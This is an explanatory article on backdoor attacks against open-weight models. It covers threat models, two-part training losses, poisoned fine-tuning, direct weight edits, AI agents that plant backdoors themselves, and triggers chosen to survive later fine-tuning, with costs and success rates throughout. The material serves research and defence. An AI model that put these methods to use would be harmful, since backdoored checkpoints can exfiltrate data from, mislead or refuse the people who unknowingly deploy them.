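# What an attacker can do with only public model weights and a fine-tuning budget

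## What does an attacker with only public weights have, and what do they lack?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training means adjusting them. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint, and a public checkpoint is one that its developer has put online. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine, train it further and share the result. Researchers and companies rely on this every day, but an attacker can also alter a model to do harm, and how much harm depends largely on what the attacker can see and change.

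Language models get their weights in two stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset so that the model follows instructions, declines dangerous requests or does one job well. Developers do some fine-tuning before release, and users do more afterwards. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a public checkpoint on its own patient letters. These letters are the downstream data, which nobody outside the hospital sees.

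The attacker usually can't see the pre-training data either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training code and datasets. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) notes that such developers often disclose little about their data beyond the number of tokens. The Swiss model it describes, also called Apertus, is an exception, because its developers released the scripts for rebuilding its corpus along with the weights. An attacker can therefore study the data Apertus learned from, but cannot change what went into the finished training run. With most other models, an attacker who needs training text has to use proxy data, meaning public data that stands in for the original.

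Checkpoints circulate through model hubs, websites where anyone can upload or download a model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known hub, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Among repositories that state a parameter count, small models (fewer than one billion parameters) account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to theCUBE Research.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

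A backdoor is hidden behaviour (the payload) that a model shows only under a condition the attacker chose (the trigger). In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, the trigger is the system year 2026 and the payload is an extra command that uploads data to an outside address. In training examples with an earlier year, the agent just does its job. Triggers need not be secret words. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and cues in another language among the triggers researchers have tried. It also distinguishes backdoors from broader damage, in which fine-tuning shifts a model's safety behaviour generally, without a trigger.

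Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe how well a backdoor works. Suppose a tester gives an altered model 100 prompts that contain the trigger, and the payload appears in 95 of the answers. The attack success rate is 95%. If the model then answers 88 of 100 ordinary prompts without the trigger correctly, its clean accuracy is 88%. If the base model, the original public checkpoint, got 90 of the same prompts right, the measured drop is two points, which could easily be chance with only 100 prompts. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy as close to the base model's as possible, so that an ordinary user notices nothing.

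A backdoored model's clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with the unaltered model's. *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) put a backdoor into CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested one version on pictures of traffic signs. The attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 32.76%, the same as for the unaltered version, so the backdoor did not cause the low score.

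Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because they can include answers that would have come out the attacker's way without the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants an image filter to answer "safe" and adds the trigger to 100 images. If the filter would have passed 60 of them anyway and the trigger flips 20 of the other 40, then 80 of the 100 are labelled "safe", a plain success rate of 80%. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only changes the trigger causes, which gives 20 out of 40, or 50%.

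A third number, persistence, is the share of the original attack success rate that remains after somebody trains the altered model again on clean data. A backdoor whose success rate falls from 95% to 76% has a persistence of 80%.

### Four attackers

The private-use attacker alters a public checkpoint and runs it themselves. They can read every weight and test their copy as often as they like, and they need no trigger because they have no one to deceive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how companies that keep their weights on their own servers often surround the model with content classifiers and enforce rules of use. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the classifiers out. The private-use attacker may not know whether the model learned what they want, but they can find out by asking it.

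The republishing attacker starts with the same file and offers the altered version to others. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a fairly typical attacker, who has full read and write access to the weights, consumer hardware with some cloud machines for larger models, a small reference text and a target output of their choosing. The attacker cannot see the victim's private training data or prompts, or watch the model once it is running. Li and colleagues divide what the attacker may know into the victim's task and data, the victim's fine-tuning settings, and the defences in place. Studies differ on how much of this they assume the attacker knows. Dabholkar and colleagues assume partial knowledge of the task, for instance that the victim will use the model to screen images.

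The attacker also needs people to use the altered model. *SilentCall* assumes that users choose models by their reported benchmark scores and do not inspect the weights, and Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who advertises the altered model as better than the original at certain tasks. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) goes further, claiming that people who download a model typically can neither inspect its training data nor compare it with the original weights. The claim about training data is right for most models, but the claim about the original weights is more doubtful, because they are often available on the same hub.

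The pre-training data poisoner acts much earlier, placing documents where a developer's web crawlers are likely to collect them. They can read the public web, but there is no finished model to examine yet. They have to guess whether the crawler will collect their pages, whether the developer's filters will discard them, and how later stages of training will affect any behaviour the model learns from them.

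*Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors in pre-trained language models, assumes a malicious developer who controls the training corpus, architecture and training settings, and who can poison data or manipulate weights directly. It also assumes that this developer cannot see the victim's downstream data, fine-tuning configuration or running environment. After the model is released, the malicious developer knows no more than a republishing attacker about what the hospital will do with it.

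| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-use attacker | All weights of the public checkpoint | Their own copy | Very little, since they are also the user |
| Republishing attacker | All weights of the public checkpoint, plus any proxy data they gather | The copy they upload | Who will install it, the downstream data, later training, prompts and checks |
| Pre-training data poisoner | The public web, and no weights before release | Documents that may enter the corpus | Whether the documents get in, the rest of the corpus, the architecture, all later training |
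| Malicious developer | Everything up to release | Architecture, data and weights | The downstream data, later training, prompts and checks |

Some papers cover more than one row. For example, *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) covers both a dishonest provider and an outsider who uses substitute images and republishes someone else's model.

### Why the four do not form a ladder

The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates control of training data, which means inserting or modifying training samples, from control of the model, which means modifying its parameters. It gives openly accessible weights as an example of model control. The poisoner, who gets in at the start of training, has some control of the data and none of the model. The republishing attacker, who gets in only after training ends, has full control of their own copy of the model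 but cannot change the data behind the original. Attackers therefore can't be ranked from weakest to strongest by how early they act.

If the poisoner succeeds, the developer's official release carries the backdoor and every honest copy inherits it, whereas the republishing attacker has to lure people to a particular copy. But the republishing attacker can measure the attack success rate before anyone else sees the model and retry a failed attempt the same afternoon, while the poisoner may wait months to learn whether the attack worked. Only a malicious developer can both test the backdoor before release and ship it in the official model.

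The budget for poisoning pre-training data is measured in documents, so it can't be compared directly with a fine-tuning budget. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested attackers who control 0.1% of the training data, and for one simple payload 0.001% was enough. If the required share is fixed, 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 billion tokens, a lot for one person to write and place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) disputes measuring by share. It found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents sufficed for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean data. Whichever measure is right, we can't use it to estimate what an attacker with the weights must spend. Li and colleagues exclude large-scale pre-training poisoning from their survey of fine-tuning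 attacks largely because they judge its resources and capabilities too different.

### What the download saves

People who start from public weights pay mainly in computation, and a standard rule of thumb gives the scale. Training a model takes about

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, or 4, the split that *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses. The rule holds for fine-tuning as well as pre-training; *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to both, and counts a token again each time the training run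 passes over it.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and an attacker who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount behind the smaller Apertus model, takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

which is also the figure that *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens. The second number is 1.5 million times the first. On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second, a realistic rate for one data-centre chip, the fine-tuning would take 80 minutes and the pre-training about 228 years. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used up to 4,096 processors at once.

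The figure of 6 operations per parameter per token is approximate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports pre-training runs that used about 8.32, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. This hardly affects the comparison, because the constant cancels if both runs work the same way. The model size also cancels, which leaves only the ratio of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same two quantities of text would therefore show the same gap, a factor of 1.5 million.

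The size of the attacker's dataset could change the ratio, and 10 million tokens may be too low an estimate. *SilentCall* draws two training examples from each of about 9,000 conversations, so 10 million tokens would allow about 550 tokens per example, which is short for a conversation of several turns. With ten times as much text, the ratio would still be 150,000. The rule also omits failed attempts and the hours spent preparing data, which may well cost more than the processor time for a small run.

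Guo and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who cannot afford even to fine-tune. Since fine-tuning can take just 80 minutes on one chip, this seems more like a restriction they chose than a description of real budgets. Being unable to fine-tune has since become less of a limitation, because attackers can edit weights directly. Dabholkar and colleagues had commercial AI agents rewrite selected weights in image-reading models of up to 4 billion parameters, without any training, for less than $30 per model in fees.

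An attacker who can pay for $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations cannot repeat the pre-training with a different corpus, so they largely have to accept the model's existing knowledge and the gaps in it. They do still get a capable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

### Three aims

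People alter or misuse open models for different reasons, and some of the four attackers are better placed than others to achieve each goal. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by goal into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. For someone who holds the weights, the first two are much the same, because both involve changing how the model behaves for other people, so that it either stops working or works for the attacker. The usual method is a backdoor, which needs a victim who runs the altered model, so it is useful to the republishing attacker but not to someone working alone.

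An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a victim. In one form of the attack that Li and colleagues describe, the attacker prepares a checkpoint so that, after a victim fine-tunes it on private records, queries to the finished model reveal whether a particular record was among them. The model's answers to ordinary users can still look normal. Stealing data and altering a model's behaviour can overlap. The payload in *SilentCall* is altered behaviour whose only purpose is to steal data, though it takes what the agent can reach while it works, whereas the prepared checkpoint exposes what the victim trained on.

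The remaining aim is to use the model's own abilities, for instance to get help that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST counts removing refusals by fine-tuning as a form of misuse. An attacker who does this for private use lacks almost nothing, because they do not have to guess anyone's downstream data or get past anyone's checks, and no later user will train their changes away.

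## How can a backdoor be put into a downloaded model without its original training data?

An attacker who republishes a model must keep it working normally for other users, which is harder than altering a model for private use. Training only on examples of the payload tends to damage the model's other abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes, and the attacker doesn't have the original training data to repair the damage. The usual solution is to train for ordinary behaviour and the payload at the same time.

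### A loss with two parts

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe an attacker who looks for the weights that make a weighted sum of two losses as small as possible. In shortened notation, that is

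$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, which start at the values in the public checkpoint. The clean loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is an average over ordinary prompts, each paired with a normal answer. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}$ is an average over prompts that contain the trigger, each paired with the payload. $\lambda$ sets how much the payload counts compared with ordinary behaviour.

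For language models, both losses are usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. If the trigger is present and the model gives the payload a probability of 0.01, the backdoor loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, so raising it further can reduce the loss only slightly, and the clean loss has more influence on training.

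This formula does not use the pre-training corpus. The attacker needs only ordinary prompts with acceptable answers, which can come from proxy data. Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, is a common choice.

The base model can also supply the answers, because the attacker still has an untouched copy. Instead of asking whether the altered model's answer is correct, the attacker measures how far it has moved from the base model's. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives the possible outputs probabilities $p_k$ and the altered model gives them $q_k$, then

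$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the base model and its probability under the altered model, with each output weighted by its probability under the base model. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. For example, if the base model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive and the altered model assigns 60%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. An attacker who uses this as the clean loss needs inputs but no labels.

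*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has neither the original training data nor any data from the same distribution. For example, the attacker downloads a face-recognition model and fine-tunes it on photographs of Alice, who is not registered in an access-control system, until the model identifies her as Candy, who is. The paper calls this trigger-free because the attacker adds nothing to the photograph, though Alice's face acts as the trigger. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the attacker penalises the cross-entropy between the base model's outputs $p$ and the fine-tuned model's outputs $q$, $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. Because the base model is frozen, this equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so reducing one reduces the other.

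Whichever substitute the attacker uses, it protects behaviour mainly on the kinds of input the attacker included. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an older method called logit anchoring, which keeps the altered model's raw output scores close to the base model's. The paper used this method to put a sentiment backdoor into GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 34.6 when the attacker had 15 examples, and to 33.4 with 67,349. The extra data did not help, presumably because all of it was sentences from film reviews.

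### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

The most direct way to reduce the two-part loss is to write examples that pair the trigger with the payload, mix them with ordinary ones and fine-tune on the mixture. In 2024 this looked inefficient and damaging to the model. In the same *BadEdit* experiments, plain poisoned fine-tuning of GPT2-XL needed 1,500 examples to reach a 97% attack success rate, and the model lost about a quarter of its question-answering score. With 15 examples, the success rate was 74% and the damage was nearly as bad.

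More recent models need fewer examples. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent carry out the whole attack. The agent picked a natural-sounding trigger phrase, wrote the poisoned examples, reviewed its own work and launched the fine-tuning. In one test, questions about "fast food" made the model recommend McDonald's. In another, the trigger made it say that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of poisoned examples, each mixed with 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca.

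| Payload and model | 10 poisoned | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| Recommendation, Mistral 7B | 46% | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Recommendation, Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 63% | 82% | 95% |
| False claim, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| False claim, Mistral 7B | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False claim, Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |

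With 200 poisoned examples, five of the six backdoors worked at least 94% of the time. The exception was the false claim in Qwen2.5, which fell short of the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Hand-written triggers did somewhat better on that backdoor, at 69% to 90%. With ten examples, success rates ranged from 13% to 61%, so an attacker with very little data could not count on success.

A complete attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 32 cents, nearly all of it for renting one data-centre processor. Fine-tuning took five and a half of those minutes and used LoRA, which saves computation by training small added matrices instead of the full set of weights.

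The loss of clean accuracy is harder to determine. On ordinary prompts, the Llama model with the recommendation backdoor scored 7.10 after 10 poisoned examples and 7.18 after 200, so the additional examples did no visible harm. But the main results compare attacks with one another, not with the unaltered model, so the effect of the first ten examples is unknown.

A task with longer inputs was much harder to subvert. *AutoBackdoor* describes an attempt to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to review scientific papers, answer "strong accept" whenever a paper contained the trigger. The success rate reached only 56%, even when half the training examples were poisoned and the model had first learned to review papers normally. Without that first stage, the attack did far worse. The paper suggests that a short trigger may have less influence in a very long input.

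Mahmoud and colleagues found that fine-tuned backdoors also work in larger models. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families with up to 32 billion parameters, and success rates were often between 80% and 100%. The payloads included refusing harmless requests and printing a fixed message. But in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, a backdoor meant to make the model give bad advice to users in a particular country worked only 32% of the time.

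### Tying a trigger to an internal representation

To write poisoned examples about fast food, the attacker has to know roughly what people will ask the model. But a hospital that adapts a public checkpoint to sort patient letters will choose its own categories, and an attacker can't write examples for labels that don't exist yet. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by choosing a target inside the model instead of a label.

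They worked mainly with BERT, a 110-million-parameter Google language model that people typically adapt to sort or label text. BERT puts a special marker in front of the text and turns every token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. To build a classifier, a user adds a small final layer, the classification head, which uses this vector to assign a label, and then fine-tunes the model and the head together.

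The attack makes the summary vector take a fixed value whenever the trigger appears. In the paper's example, the trigger is the book title *Don Quixote* and the fixed value is a vector of all ones. Given "I love the book" followed by a Harry Potter title, a finished sentiment classifier computes a vector of mixed values such as −0.89 and 0.88, and labels the sentence positive. If the title is *Don Quixote*, every number in the vector becomes 1.00 and the classifier wrongly labels the sentence negative.

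To train this in, Shen and colleagues made two copies of BERT and froze one as a reference. Write $T_i$ for the altered copy's vector at position $i$, $T_i'$ for the frozen copy's, $T_0$ for the summary vector and $V$ for the vector of all ones. Leaving out constant factors, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \sum_i \lVert T_i - T_i' \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \lVert T_0 - V \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert T_i - T_i' \rVert^2$$

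On ordinary text, the altered model must produce the same vectors as the base model. When the text contains the trigger, the summary vector must change to $V$ and the others must stay the same. Neither formula uses labels, so the same trigger can work in both a spam filter and a sentiment classifier built from one altered checkpoint.

The price is that the attacker can't fully choose the final label. The user's head starts from random values and learns from data the attacker never sees, and it alone decides what a vector of all ones means. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vector has just two numbers and the head computes a score

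$$s = w \cdot V + b$$

and answers "positive" when $s$ is above zero. The attacker has fixed $V = (1, 1)$. If one user's training ends with $w = (2, -3)$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is −0.5 and the trigger means "negative". Another user ends with $w = (3, -2)$ and the same $b$. The score is now 1.5, and the same trigger means "positive".

The attacker can hedge by planting a second trigger tied to the opposite vector, $-V$. Its score is $-w \cdot V + b$, which has the opposite sign to the first trigger's score whenever $w \cdot V$ is larger in absolute value than $b$. For the first user above, the second trigger's score is 1.5, so it gives "positive" where the first gives "negative". The attacker then has to query the finished classifier to learn which trigger produces which label.

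With more than two labels, the attacker needs more triggers. Shen and colleagues divided the vector into three blocks and set each block to all ones or all minus ones, which gave eight fixed vectors for eight triggers. On a news dataset with four categories, the triggers reached 95% of the labels on average. On a YouTube dataset with nine categories, they reached 68%, out of a maximum of 89% for eight triggers. Doubling the number of triggers raised the figure to 82%. An attacker may therefore be unable to force a particular label, though it is easier to just make the classifier wrong.

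In most of their tests, they planted nine triggers using 280,000 passages, 100,000 of them clean, from WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so by the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass over the passages would take at most about 20 minutes on a chip that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need the downstream data. It is weaker evidence that they don't need the pre-training data, because the paper describes WikiText as data on which BERT was originally trained.

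When Shen and colleagues inserted each of six triggers once at the start of a text, the attack's success rate ranged from 60% to 99% and averaged 78%. Accuracy on text without a trigger stayed close to that of an unaltered BERT. The method also worked on a task that labels every word. A model that had correctly labelled 98% of the names in a text labelled none of them correctly once the trigger was added.

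These results are from 2021, and many people now download text-generating models and never add a classification head. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) used small public proxy datasets to link a trigger to an internal direction in chat models.

### Editing the weights directly

When an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning, the training process determines how the trigger produces the payload, and it usually changes a large share of the weights. An attacker who can read every weight may instead calculate a small change and edit the weights directly.

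*BadEdit* (2024) did this by treating one kind of layer as a memory. A vector $k$ arriving at the layer acts as a key, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix $W$ retrieves a value. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that keeps this quantity small:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert$$

$K$ and $V$ are the keys and values the layer already holds. $K_b$ contains the keys that the trigger produces, and $V_b$ contains the values that would make the model output the payload. This applies the same two-part objective to a few layers. A short optimisation finds $V_b$, and a formula then gives an approximate solution for $\Delta$.

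The attack used 15 labelled examples and took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL and 380 seconds on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Its success rate was practically 100% on two text-classification tasks. Performance on clean inputs fell by less than 1%. The question-answering score fell only from 44.5 to 44.3, whereas fine-tuning had cut it by a quarter.

The attacker needs some proxy data in addition to the 15 examples, because estimating what the layer already holds requires running a sample of other text through the model. One of the clean scores was also easy to preserve. Without examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL judged sentiment correctly 57.8% of the time before the attack, and guessing would give about 50%. The score with examples in the prompt, which went from 86.12% to 86.08%, is better evidence that the attack preserves clean performance.

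Guo and colleagues, also in 2024, backdoored image models without any training, but their method changes more than the weights. They inserted a lookup table between the image encoder and the rest of the model. The table stores the encoding of a small trigger patch, the patch's position and the encoding of a picture from the target class, such as a cat. If the patch appears at that position in an input image, the table replaces the encoding of the whole image with the cat's.

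The attack success rate was 100% in every classification test. Clean accuracy did not change when the trigger was a grey square, but a white square lowered it by up to two percentage points because some ordinary photographs have a white patch in that corner. The table is also an extra component, so anyone who compared the model's structure with the original would see it.

By late 2026 AI models could do the editing themselves, as in the attacks on image-reading models by Dabholkar and colleagues. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, the weights of a small target model and a written description of a backdoor. The backdoor had to make the target call positive reviews negative whenever a lone section sign (§) followed the word "Sentiment:", but not when similar strings, such as a doubled sign, did. DeepSeek Flash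 could probe the target and test its edits on about 770 labelled reviews, but had no gradients and no hint about where to edit.

In 17 of 18 sessions it arrived at the same kind of change, adding a simple matrix to an existing one:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, u v^{\top}$$

For an incoming vector $z$, the layer's output becomes $Wz + \alpha\,u\,(v \cdot z)$. The vector $v$ detects the trigger. If $v \cdot z$ is zero on ordinary text, the output is unchanged, and if it is large when the trigger is present, the output moves in the direction $u$, here towards "Negative". In practice the detector is never perfect. First drafts flipped 67% to 90% of triggered reviews, but they also added errors of 25 to 55 percentage points on the similar strings. Bringing those errors below 4 points on average took several rounds of testing.

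The finished backdoors had a mean success rate of 99.2%. Clean accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.3 points, and average scores on general tests fell by at most 1.7 points. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees. The target models were small, with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters.

The choice of proxy data still mattered. Liu and colleagues made their edits with either film reviews from IMDb or the shorter, more uniform business reviews from Yelp, then tested each backdoor on the other kind. At worst, edits made with IMDb reviews added about 3 points of error on the similar strings in Yelp reviews, while edits made with Yelp reviews added about 10 points on those in IMDb reviews. The trigger nearly always worked in both cases, so narrow proxy data made the backdoor less selective without making it much weaker.

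Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether AI editors could insert backdoors without even labelled examples. The editors received the weights and an instruction, but could not run the target model or compute gradients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still produced working backdoors in all three targets: a Qwen language model with half a billion parameters that sorted news articles, a ResNet-18 image classifier, and a very small network that read handwritten digits. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each target on poisoned data.

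| Target and starting accuracy | Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 94.79% | Poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 94.02% | 99.84% |
| | Direct edit | 100% | 94.50% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-18, 91.96% | Poisoned fine-tuning | 94.58% | 90.67% | over 99.99% |
| | Direct edit | 100% | 90.53% | 0.75% |
| Digit reader, 94.99% | Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.82% | 95.19% | 91.33% |
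| | Direct edit | 100% | 94.99% | 6 weights |

The two methods had similar clean accuracy. The direct edit did slightly better on the language model and slightly worse on the other two. But it needs less data than fine-tuning, which used poisoned copies of the task's own training set.

GPT-6 Astra was the only one of five editors to backdoor the language model successfully. The other four left the attack success rate between 0.9% and 3.5%, compared with 0.9% before any edits, and two of them cut clean accuracy to 81% and 76%. One of the four was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In every one of Liu and colleagues' sessions, a version of that model had reached at least 92% success on the reviews its edits targeted. The targets and tasks differ, so this is only a loose comparison, but the most likely reason for the gap is that in those sessions the model could test a draft, see what went wrong and fix it.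 An attacker with a public checkpoint and a few hundred public reviews can do the same.

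## Does the backdoor survive training on data the attacker never saw?

The success rates above are for altered models without further training. But a hospital that downloads such a model will probably fine-tune it on its own patient letters. This training can weaken or erase the backdoor, even though none of the letters contains the trigger and nobody at the hospital is looking for a backdoor.

### Why clean training can erase a backdoor

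Training relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight that gives how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{FT}}$ be the gradient of the user's fine-tuning loss, $g_{\text{BD}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One step of the user's training changes the backdoor loss by

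$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{BD}} \cdot g_{\text{FT}}$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The user's training weakens the backdoor by raising the backdoor loss if the inner product is negative, and strengthens it if the inner product is positive. Some attackers build backdoors that only the user's fine-tuning activates.

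Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the backdoor loss is $(1, 2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. If the user's gradient is $(3, -2)$, the inner product is $3 - 4 = -1$ and the backdoor loss rises by about 0.1. If the user's gradient is $(3, -1)$, the inner product is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the backdoor loss falls by about 0.1. The trigger is absent from the user's data in both cases, so the backdoor changes only because it shares weights with the user's task.

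An attacker can reduce this sharing by choosing a rare word as the trigger. A language model keeps a separate vector for every token, and when a user fine-tunes a classifier, the vector of a token that never appears in the data receives almost no gradient. A letter pair like "tq" is rare in ordinary text, so its vector barely changes. The layers that process the vector do change, so the protection is only partial. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) described a similar effect in image networks, where the neurons that respond to the trigger stay inactive on clean data, so fine-tuning barely changes them. Its remedy was to delete the inactive neurons before fine-tuning.

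### A penalty for conflicting gradients

The attacker would ideally look for weights that still have a low backdoor loss after the user's fine-tuning. Doing this exactly would mean simulating the whole of that fine-tuning for every candidate set of weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used the first-order formula as a shortcut. Only a negative inner product harms the backdoor, so they added a penalty for it:

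$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\,g_{\text{BD}} \cdot g_{\text{FT}}\right)$$

In the two-weight example, the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first user and zero for the second. An attacker without the user's data has to estimate $g_{\text{FT}}$ from proxy data for a similar task. Kurita and colleagues also tried starting each trigger word with the average vector of ten words that already suggest the target label, such as "great" for a positive review.

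The method was tested on BERT, the small Google model from the previous section. The table gives the share of texts from the other class that the fine-tuned classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present.

| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With penalty | With penalty and new trigger vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | User's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
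| Film reviews | IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Offensive posts | User's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive posts | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Spam | User's dataset | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

For film reviews, proxy data worked as well as the user's own dataset. The penalty contributed less to this result than the IMDb row suggests, because plain poisoning also reached 100% with Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy. The attack largely failed on spam. Plain poisoning has high figures there because it ruined the classifier, whose score on clean email fell from 99 to 41. With the penalty and the user's own dataset, the clean score stayed at 98.8 but the backdoor almost disappeared. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a trigger word cannot outweigh the strong signals already in spam.

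The user's training settings mattered too. When the user took larger steps on smaller batches of data, the strongest version of the film-review attack fell to between 50% and 63%. The version with only the penalty fell to between 10% and 51%, and with two of the three proxies it did worse than plain poisoning. This drop is to be expected, because the attack relies on a formula that holds for small steps. An unaltered model lost two points of accuracy under these settings, a fairly small loss for the user.

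### Choosing the trigger instead

Kurita and colleagues fixed the trigger and adjusted the weights to suit it. P-Trojan, the method in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), first searches for a trigger, a string of tokens that makes the backdoor gradient and the clean-task gradient point in similar directions. It then inserts the backdoor by ordinary poisoned fine-tuning. The search measures this alignment with cosine similarity, the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

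The experiments used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model that judges film reviews reply that it could not answer. After release, a simulated user trained the model twice, first on clean film reviews to try to remove the backdoor, then on mathematics problems and short programming tasks. For comparison, the researchers also tried a trigger made of rare tokens and another optimised only to make the payload more likely.

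| Model | Trigger | Success at release | After clean-up | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Rare tokens | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| | Optimised for the payload | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Optimised for the payload | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
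| | Optimised for the payload | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

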